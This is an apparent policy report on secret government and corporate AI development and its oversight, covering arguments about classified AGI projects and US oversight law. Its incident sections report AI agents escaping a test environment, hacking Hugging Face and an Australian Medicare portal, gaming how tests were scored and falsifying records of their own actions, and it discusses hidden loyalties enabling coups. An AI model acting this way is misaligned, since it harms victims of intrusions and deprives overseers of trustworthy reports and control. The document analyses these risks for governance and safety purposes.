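Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept part of this argument. They work at MIRI, which now campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development. They think a US national project would have advantages over competing companies because it could impose safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. They still consider such a project unacceptably dangerous, partly because it would probably provoke an arms race.

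Secrecy makes such a lead harder to use, because the project can't be sure how long the lead is. Suppose its managers believe they are twelve months ahead and plan a six-month pause for safety work. If a rival has secretly copied their methods and is only four months behind, it will overtake them during the pause. Managers who suspect this may cancel the pause, even if they are wrong. A secret pause also gives the rival no reason to slow down, because it can't see the pause.

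Developers can slow down in public too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company delayed some of its most advanced training and locked away the weights of the main model involved, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI might have done the same in private, but outsiders would have had no way to know.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

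The best-known argument against secrecy comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company builds AGI and keeps it secret for months while using it to speed up its own research.
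2. The company's leaders tell the White House, which helps them keep the secret.
3. Only a few dozen people check whether the system is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials decides which of their warnings to act on.
4. That group probably trusts a system that is misaligned.
5. If the system does turn out to be aligned, the same few people control something more powerful than any government has had before.
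6. China learns of the project anyway, so the secrecy mainly keeps Americans in the dark.

In the second step, a company's secret could become a state secret without anyone planning a Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo points out that a president who hears about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But if the company has already told the president that it needs help keeping the technology from China, the whistleblower looks like a traitor. The White House could then improve security, discourage leaks and discredit anyone who spoke out.

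The third step matters because the decisions would require much judgement. Developers might have to decide whether to retrain a system so that they could monitor its reasoning, which would take months and make the model less capable. They might also have to decide whom the system should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, and they could use known physics to calculate that it wouldn't. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a given training process will produce. Outside experts could challenge the developers' reasoning, but the White House would see each additional expert as another possible leak.

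Kokotajlo's fourth step depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure. Developers can notice and fix the problem when a model is bad at something, but if a model tries to stop them from noticing, a single such failure could be catastrophic once they have given it wide access. He expects hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few failures of this second kind.

A defender of secrecy could answer that a government can give outside experts clearances, and that the Manhattan Project had many of the world's best physicists. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety problem, but twenty people with full access to the training records might learn more than thousands who could only test the finished model. This is a good argument for deep access but a weaker one for secrecy, because a project could give a few experts deep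 access and still let thousands of others test the model.

The sixth step is easy to overstate. Soviet intelligence learned about the Manhattan Project early, but a terrorist group or a small state would have a much harder time learning about a secret AI project than China would. Knowing that a model exists also doesn't give anyone its weights. Kokotajlo accepts this and wants developers to keep the weights secure. He concedes that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but thinks officials will exaggerate this harm, since China will probably know most of those things already.

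### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He expected announcements to make rivals race harder, and feared that the winner would be whoever cut the most corners on safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless.

He had also treated openness as a single scale, with total secrecy at one end and free downloads of the weights at the other. He now favours a middle position in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists can't get the weights.

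Third, he used to assume that the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse that power. For example, if they had taken reckless risks to build AGI, they might ask it how to avoid standing trial.

Kokotajlo says he isn't confident about all this, and his claim about the race is the easiest to doubt. AI companies may already be going as fast as they can, but the chip shortage at the NSA and the CIA shows that governments aren't. An announcement that a company had built AGI could lead several governments to spend far more. His other two reasons don't depend on how hard rivals are racing.

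### Could a small group use a secret project to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, develop the argument about power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants to carry out orders. If AI systems can do the work of both, a leader no longer needs their consent.

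The Forethought researchers identify three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system, which could pass it on to the later models it helps create. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

The first route doesn't require secrecy. A president could announce that military AI systems will obey the president alone, and the public would at least have a chance to object. A hidden loyalty depends on secrecy, because independent experts might discover it if they could examine the model and how its developers trained it. Exclusive access can be publicly known, but it is more dangerous when nobody else knows what the insiders can do.

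A government project can involve several agencies and branches of government, which would make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty than at a company, where a chief executive might need the help of only a few engineers. But if the project were classified, an ambitious official could lawfully exclude inspectors by saying they had no "need to know", without having to explain why.

### How different is company secrecy?

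Companies already train and use powerful models out of public view, so a fair comparison is between government and corporate secrecy. Acharya and Delaney don't blame companies for all of their secrecy, because developers need time to test a model before release, and a company with a good automated researcher would rather use it than sell it to competitors.

The article warned in 2025 that an untrustworthy internal model might take over company computers, copy itself elsewhere or plant biases in its successors. It described policymakers as "flying blind" about such models. A state tier would reduce that problem for the officials with access, and some people may reasonably prefer that an elected government, rather than a company, keep such secrets.

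Company secrecy, however, is less complete than government secrecy. Developers eventually sell most of their important models, and customers find faults that the developers missed. Laws can also apply to developers' internal work. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). And a company can disclose an accident without asking a government to declassify it. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how well that worked in practice.

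### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when run as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks by themselves with software tools. Some of the agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was one that OpenAI had built for research and never intended to release, so the public would normally have heard nothing about it.

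Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the next day the company linked its own model to the attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI hadn't noticed until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

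OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July in an announcement that quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue runs a business built on sharing models, so one would expect him to think this, but he had a point here. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs. One of its own teams had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise how significant this was.

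OpenAI's information failed to reach the right people even without a need-to-know rule. That is a bad sign for classified work, where such a rule deliberately keeps teams from learning what other teams have seen.

Other AI executives publicly demanded more details, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had already promised to share more, and it published a full technical report on 26 August. It also invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

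About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's first announcement had described the agents as trying to steal test solutions. The outside researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get a passing mark on tasks that were often impossible. A developer who thinks the agents wanted the solutions will guard the solutions better, but that won't help if agents cheat because the tasks are impossible.

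The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the researchers checked contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and there is no sign of a wider plan to deceive OpenAI. Still, this is close to the kind of failure that worries Kokotajlo most, because overseers rely on the same records.

The investigation was far from fully independent. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its own systems, and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers acknowledge weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR has since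 called for much deeper access, including being able to interview staff and rerun the models.

### The Australian Medicare breach

The second case happened earlier but came to light later. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. It took some data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

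OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The message went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first looked at it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days. OpenAI caused most of the delay.

The agency found no sign of the breach before OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, saying the company had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government said the agent hadn't accessed personal information, and a minister described the data as "not particularly sensitive". The breach still led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an Australian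 AI safety law.

The tabled messages show that Albanese's officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so they weren't simply pushing for openness. If officials want to control the timing of news about a leak of health statistics, they would probably be far more cautious about disclosing an accident in a secret weapons project.

OpenAI's disclosures also had gaps. In early September outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-neglected German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then admitted that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its email to Services Australia came five days after the admission, though the timing may be a coincidence.

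### Who would have known if the work had been classified?

Suppose that the same agents had belonged to a classified US government project and had done the same things.

| Who learned of it | What happened in 2026 | What would probably have happened in a classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own staff detected the attack; OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible | It would still have detected the attack but might never have learned who was responsible |
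| Outside safety researchers | OpenAI invited three of them within about a week of its announcement | Only people with clearances could have investigated, and they couldn't have published freely |
| Australian government | OpenAI emailed it after 83 days | It might have received a private message from US intelligence, or nothing |
| General public | Hugging Face, OpenAI and Albanese made announcements | It would have heard about an unexplained attack on Hugging Face, and probably nothing about Medicare |

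The Australian government might have learned sooner, because American and Australian intelligence agencies work closely together and a call between them would have been harder to miss than an email to a public inbox. But someone in Washington would first have had to decide to admit that a secret American system had broken into an ally's computers. Since Australia hadn't noticed the break-in, staying silent would have carried little immediate risk.

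A classified project might also have prevented both breaches. OpenAI described its test environment as highly isolated, but the environment still had an indirect connection to the internet. Many secret networks have no such connection, so the agents would have had much more trouble getting out. This advantage comes from the isolation, which a company could also build into test sites for unclassified work.

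An agency also can't keep its models isolated indefinitely if it wants to use them against foreign computers. If a model then attacked the wrong target, the victim would have good reason to suspect deliberate espionage. OpenAI could plausibly tell Australia that its agent had acted without instructions, but the NSA would struggle to convince China of that, particularly if it had never admitted having the model.

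The Medicare breach may have come to light only because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed its own. OpenAI appears to have found the Medicare case in the broad review of past runs that followed the July attack. A secret project could order a similar review, but would face less pressure to do so if nobody outside knew about the first accident.

Reporting rules don't always require even companies to disclose incidents publicly. The European code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to authorities rather than the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Misbehaviour that causes neither a breach nor measurable harm, like the posts on the wiki, doesn't clearly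 fit any of the categories. So the realistic alternative to classification is partial openness, in which companies, victims and outside researchers can each reveal part of what happened.

### Which dangers come from secrecy itself?

Critics of a secret government AI project often combine three complaints: that it would be secret, that one group would control it, and that it would be rushed. These are separate problems, since a government could rush a single national project that it had announced and whose test results it published, or classify a slow, careful one.

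The risk of losing control of a model seems to depend most on haste. Barnett and Scher rate that risk as high both for a US national project and for continued competition between lightly regulated companies, and as low only if countries agree to halt frontier development. The events at OpenAI fit this view. After the incident on 5 July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed its hacking tests before it understood what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again. Classification rules did not cause that mistake, but secrecy could have made it harder for outsiders to discover.

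Central control explains more of the danger of war and of lasting authoritarian rule than secrecy does. Barnett and Scher rate both risks as high for a national project and medium for competing companies, and they don't assume that the national project is secret. Publishing the project's safety reports wouldn't stop China from fearing a decisive American lead, and it wouldn't take command of the system away from the president.

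Secrecy prevents victims from learning who harmed them, makes it easier to build a hidden loyalty into a model, and keeps outside experts from correcting a mistaken account of an accident. It also leads rivals to guess at a project's purpose and progress, perhaps wrongly. Most of this damage comes from hiding what a model can do, how it has failed, and who gives it orders, and very little comes from keeping its weights secret.

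## Where would existing oversight fail to reach classified AI work?

Hiding a model's failures from the public would do less harm if someone independent could examine them in private. In the United States, that job belongs to congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the courts and employees who report abuses. All have access to some secret programmes, but lawmakers designed their powers to check money, legality and documents. None has a routine right to test a model, and the main reporting laws don't require an agency to tell them when a model fails its tests.

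### What Congress hears

The National Security Act requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of what the intelligence agencies do, including significant plans and significant intelligence failures. If an NSA model deceived its testers but no operation went wrong, the agency could argue that it had no intelligence failure to report.

The Pentagon reports military programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees. Under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, it must notify these committees and wait 30 days before starting a special access programme. It must also send them an annual report that briefly describes each programme, its milestones and its costs. The defence secretary can leave out details that would harm national security, but must then give them to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee. Programmes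 handled this way are called waived programmes. The usual count of eight informed members covers only the four full committees, but the law also names two appropriations subcommittees, so up to 12 members could be informed.

The waiver power doesn't cover the 30-day notice, so on paper the committees should at least learn that a new programme exists. But according to a note in the Code, the requirement to send annual reports ended on 31 December 2021. Unless Congress has renewed it elsewhere, the Pentagon now sends them by choice.

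A project at the nuclear weapons laboratories would face a weaker rule, because a parallel section of the U.S. Code lets the head of the agency that runs them waive even the 30-day notice and inform only the senior members. The Pentagon can also restrict a programme through "alternative compensatory control measures", which limit access without creating a formal special access programme. According to PolicyRisk, a programme under these measures can start early if waiting would cause exceptionally grave harm, but the Pentagon must tell the committees within 10 days. The same law bars the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defence committees' access to classified programmes.

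None of these rules requires a programme to report how its model behaves. A programme could truthfully report that it had trained a model on time and within budget, and leave out that the model had tried to escape its test environment. An agency that adapted a company's model might not report a new programme, because it could treat the model as an upgrade to an existing programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Rocket Redux*, the Senate Armed Services Committee complained in the early 1990s that the Pentagon was using "umbrella" programmes to hide how many it really had, and was denying access to committee staff.

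According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), the Pentagon thought Congress had enough information and further legislation was unnecessary, and opponents of more reporting feared that it would expose secret budgets to foreign spies. That worry is reasonable for a list of programmes but applies less to a cleared expert telling a committee that a model failed a test. However, few committee staff have both the clearance and the technical knowledge to ask for such a briefing, and Congress closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

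### Inspectors general and the GAO

An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog. Under a 1978 law, inspectors general can demand records, question staff and report serious problems to Congress. They have better access to secret programmes than almost anyone else outside them. However, the defence secretary can stop an audit involving intelligence or sensitive operations on national security grounds, and the CIA's director has a similar power. Congress must be told in both cases, but only after the audit has stopped.

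The independence of inspectors general also depends on job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Even a determined inspector general would find a frontier model hard to audit. When the Pentagon's auditors examined the Timber Wind nuclear rocket, one engineer helped them understand the technology. To audit a secret model, they would need a copy of the weights, secure chips to run it on and people who know how to test it. Without these, they would have to rely on the programme's own records, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records in the summer of 2026.

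The GAO works for Congress, so agency heads can't dismiss its staff. It has reviewed special access programmes, including Timber Wind. It is weaker with the intelligence agencies, which have long argued that only the intelligence committees should oversee them. The GAO can sue most agencies for records, but not over foreign intelligence activities that the president has put off limits. Even access only lets it read documents, which may not show what a model would do in a new situation.

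### Courts, records requests and whistleblowers

A court can act only when someone brings a case, and that person usually has to show a specific injury. If a secret model wrongly flags someone as a security threat, that person might never learn that a model was involved. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their messages.

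The government can also withhold evidence by claiming that it contains state secrets. The Supreme Court established the modern form of this state secrets privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed when an Air Force bomber crashed. The Court let the Air Force keep the accident report secret, and no judge read it. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and said little about the secret equipment on board. A court today could also wrongly let the government withhold the records of an AI accident, especially if the judge had no independent expert to explain them.

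The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request government records, but it exempts classified ones. An agency can refuse even to confirm that a record exists. When asked for records on its frontier model review, the government refused to release any of the 60 pages. Much of the evidence about an AI model also belongs to its developer, and the act doesn't apply to a company's own files. If a company has given files to an agency, it can ask the agency to withhold trade secrets in them.

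That leaves people inside the programme. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee or contractor with an "urgent concern" can report it in three steps:

1. The person takes the complaint to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible.
3. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

A cleared OpenAI or Anthropic engineer working on an intelligence contract could use this channel. It can fail at the third step, when the director of national intelligence must send the complaint to Congress. In 2019, an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible, but the acting director missed the deadline for sending it.

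For AI, the definition of an urgent concern may be the bigger problem. It covers serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress, but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. Suppose an engineer has test results suggesting that a model is hiding some of its abilities. The results are ambiguous, nobody has broken a law, and the engineer's managers, who consider the model safe enough to use, could describe the complaint as a disagreement about acceptable risk. The engineer couldn't ask an outside laboratory to repeat the test, and would in effect lose the job if the agency suspended their clearance. The law forbids agencies from using clearances to retaliate, but the engineer would have to appeal mainly to officials rather than to a court.

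### What went wrong in earlier secret programmes

In the 1940s, Manhattan Project doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body absorbs and excretes it. In December 1946, one of the project's former medical officials recommended releasing a report on two of these patients, but the new Atomic Energy Commission refused. President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in the 1990s to investigate such experiments. The committee's *The AEC's Reaction* quotes a declassification officer who feared a "devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity.

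Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory thought that publication would not hurt the national interest, but the commission kept the reports secret anyway. A 1947 memo, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994), extended the secrecy to any document on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". A fuller 1950 report on the injections became the basis of widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public couldn't get it until 1971.

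The commission responded to the injections by requiring doctors in future experiments to have the patient's informed consent and a reasonable hope that the treatment would help. But it would declassify only the experiments that had followed these rules, so the ones that broke them stayed hidden. In 1953 the Pentagon went further and kept its own rules on human experiments secret, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. People can't invoke secret rules meant to protect them, even though such rules can still bind officials.

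The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments examined the Green Run, a 1949 test in which the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released radioactive material into the air. Modern environmental law generally requires a public review before such a release, but the committee found it unclear whether current laws would prevent another one, because secrecy can undermine the review.

Timber Wind is less disturbing, but it more closely resembles a secret AI project because it involved a speculative technology and a hurried schedule. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The Timber Wind Special Access Program* (1992) found that the Pentagon's missile defence organisation had budgeted about $139 million for the project between 1987 and 1991. Only 100 people knew that the organisation had started the project.

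The organisation's director said the extra secrecy was meant to hide the link between the reactor and missile defence, stop the Soviet Union from copying or countering it, and gain a decisive head start. The auditors found all three reasons weak. Missile defence was the organisation's public mission, and unclassified studies had discussed nuclear rockets for decades. There was little head start to protect, since the director expected a working engine in three to five years but experts thought the technology needed 17. Because so few people knew about the rocket, there had been little open debate about its feasibility, cost or safety.

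A Pentagon official gave a fourth reason, that some colleagues had worried the Soviet Union would see the programme as a breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The auditors replied that the classification order of the time, like today's, forbade classifying information to conceal violations of law. When the Air Force took over the work in October 1991 and announced it publicly, the missile defence organisation kept hiding its own role for reasons unrelated to national security.

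The audit also found adequate controls over the test plans and no illegal tests, and the programme's managers rejected its main conclusions. But it took place only because someone outside the Pentagon, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, had complained. Even after this exposure, the Air Force set up another unacknowledged nuclear rocket programme, Lofty Thunder, according to the Federation's *POW/MIA Secrecy*.

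In 1997 a government commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, which had considered the system as a whole, unanimously described secrecy as a form of regulation whose rules the public can't see. It found that too much secrecy leaves policymakers badly informed, makes officials harder to hold to account, and weakens protection for the secrets that matter, because people stop taking the labels seriously. One of Moynihan's examples was Venona, the Army's project to decode Soviet spies' messages, which military leaders apparently kept from President Harry Truman. The commission wanted Congress to define in law what the government may keep secret and for how long, but Congress never passed such a law.

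### The double black box

In the older cases, an investigator who got access could read a memo and learn what officials had done and why. A secret AI system may offer no such explanation. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council under President Biden, calls this a "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around national security work (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025, *The Double Black Box*). The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its users may be unable to trace.

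Government secrecy and the opacity of AI models each make the other harder to overcome. Outside researchers can't probe a secret model to learn how it works, and a cleared official who opens its files finds only numbers that don't explain its behavior.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, describes what particular overseers might not learn. An agency's lawyers may be unable to find out what data a model was trained on, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know whether AI caused a weapon to fail or produced a key intelligence report, so they can't tell which incidents deserve an investigation.

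Deeks looks mainly to Congress for remedies. She proposes a law that would restrict high-risk national security AI and require reports on it, much as existing law requires for covert action. Congress would also receive notice of certain AI decisions, much as the War Powers Resolution requires presidents to report when they send forces into hostilities. The law would ban AI from nuclear command and control and create a joint committee on AI. She also suggests an expert board with access to secrets and wants agencies to practise "radical transparency" about how they intend to use AI.

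She doubts that Congress will want this role, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China. She also considers whether companies, allies and state governments could restrain the executive. Companies may make matters worse by exaggerating how reliable their systems are or refusing to share data. International rules are unlikely to help soon, because governments disagree about what the rules should be.

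Patel adds a more basic objection to the reporting proposals. Covert actions and military deployments are separate events, so a president can report each one. A model that advises commanders may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions it wanted reported, and would need staff who understood the reports. Deeks expects the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance to ask about a model's training data and error rates. Patel doubts it would unless Congress required it to.

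The proposed board might resemble the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that can review secret counterterrorism programmes. That precedent is discouraging, because in January 2025 Trump removed the body's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

Patel is more hopeful about publishing specific documents. Congress has required officials to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release, and even the redacted versions have helped outsiders judge whether agencies were following the law. Publication could also work for rulings or inventories about AI. It would work less well for a secret frontier project, since a description of the project's uses wouldn't reveal much about a model still in training.

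### What happened to the 2024 rules

Deeks observes that only the executive has imposed substantive rules on its own national security AI. The most detailed set came from President Biden in October 2024, in National Security Memorandum 25 and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework listed nine prohibited uses. Agencies could not, for example:

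- track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- let AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A second list covered "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before using AI for these, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and, where feasible, have it reviewed by someone who hadn't helped develop it. Agencies also had to keep an annual inventory of these uses and clarify how staff could report concerns. They could waive a safeguard for a year at a time, but had to publish the number of waivers.

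Under this framework, the executive branch still mostly supervised itself. The reviewer could work for the same agency, the inventory went to the president's national security adviser, and nobody could enforce the framework in court. It also depended on the president's support. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

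The new memorandum prohibits the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It requires systems to be reliable and controllable and orders the agencies to develop standard tests. It leaves the detailed rules to a separate policy, which was due with a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. The government had apparently not published a replacement policy by early December, so outsiders can't tell which of the nine prohibitions survive, if any.

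People disagree about how much changed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, stresses the loss of the lists and required safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats the memorandum and that month's executive order as more cautious than Trump's earlier approach to AI companies.

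*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains assessments of the memo by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity than change, because both Biden and Trump held human commanders responsible. He questions whether people will trust Trump’s White House to apply the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the new approach moves testing from a civilian standards body into the national security agencies. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law.

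Horowitz may be right about the principle, but overseers also need documents to review. Under the previous policy, an inspector general or a committee could have asked an agency for its inventory, risk assessments and waivers. Without a replacement policy, they may not know which documents should exist. It is also uncertain how autonomous weapons will be tested, because the memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on them. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' control over the use of force.

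The memorandum also weakens companies as a check. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Commanders have good reason to want the first rule, since it prevents a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of a battle. But it also means that a developer that found a dangerous fault in a classified version of its model would need the government's permission to fix it.

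### Which AI laws exempt national security

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as government agencies. If someone later uses such a system for ordinary policing or another civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must still follow the Act's rules for that model, even if an army uses a copy. The exemption therefore matters most for a version that a company or agency adapts only for secret work. A government model that nobody put on the European market would be outside most of the Act even without the exemption.

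In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty excludes national defence, and countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the treaty creates no inspector to check that they do.

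American states can regulate the companies in their territory, but the Constitution prevents them from directly regulating federal agencies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects some employees who raise concerns. But its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the lawful activity of the federal government, and its protections don't entitle anyone to reveal classified information. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, exempted most work under Pentagon contracts.

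These laws therefore cover a commercial model better than the classified versions derived from it. If a commercial model failed dangerously in a company's own laboratory, the company might have to tell California, but it might be forbidden to report the same failure in a version it had trained for the NSA.

### Who can examine each form of classified work?

The table compares overseers' access to each form of classified AI work. In the last column, "independent" describes someone who can examine the work and doesn't answer to the agency running it. Members of Congress are independent in this sense, but they rarely have the means to test a model.

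| Form | Congress | Inspectors general and the GAO | Courts and records requests | What nobody independent can routinely examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified use | Committees can request briefings | Can audit contracts and investigate misuse | Have produced redacted contracts | What officials ask the model and how they act on its answers |
| Classified adaptation | May hear of it only as part of a larger programme | Can read test records, but have few people able to repeat the tests | Probably nothing | How the adapted version behaves |
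| Classified review | Can ask for the criteria, but Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary | Can audit the agencies' procedures | Have produced an index and redacted pages | Whether the test is sound and officials apply it fairly |
| Classified findings | Depends on what companies and agencies choose to report | Can examine the government's part, but have little access to the company's research | A court could order a company to produce documents, unless the government claims state secrets | Whether the danger justifies the secrecy |
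| Secret frontier project | If waived, perhaps eight to 12 members | An agency head may be able to block an audit | Nothing, if the government denies that the project exists | The model, its training and its accidents |

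## What would governing classified AI research require?

An independent expert could examine classified AI research without making it public, but only if a law provided the clearance, the access and the power to act on a bad result. No country is known to have such a law for AI. Researchers, companies and legislators have published plans for most parts of one, usually with companies in mind. Some of those parts work badly when a government is testing its own model.

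### Seven safety features for a government project

The closest thing to a complete design is *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). It starts from a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether that would be wise. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance but doesn't say how many. The result is one researcher's informed proposal, which nobody has tried out as a whole. It has seven features:

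1. **Information escalation.** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones.
2. **Pause protocols.** Any worried member of the technical staff can stop a training run, but a longer halt needs more senior approval.
3. **Board oversight.** A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or rejects the riskiest steps.
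4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks that the project follows its safety rules, and another estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
5. **A geopolitics division.** A separate office tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises, such as the theft of the weights or an attempted coup by insiders.
6. **A verification project.** Researchers outside the core project develop ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI agreement.
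7. **An automated research plan.** The board limits how much research the project may hand over to AI systems.

The last feature would be especially hard to staff in secret. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI makes research 30 times faster, people may need 30 times as many hours to review it. A project with ten cleared reviewers would then need 300. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up.

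The plan's main drawback is delay. Before each major step, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The steps include starting a training run, moving to the later stages of training, using the model inside the project and giving it new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may know how to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model by the time someone can train one. Anyone who followed the rules would then have to stop, but leaders under pressure might lower the standard instead.

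### Public rules for secret results

A project can keep its test results secret while the public knows which tests it has to pass. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government publish, within six months, hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level. The proposal is modeled on biosafety, where anyone can look up what a laboratory handling the most dangerous viruses must do, even if its experiments are confidential.

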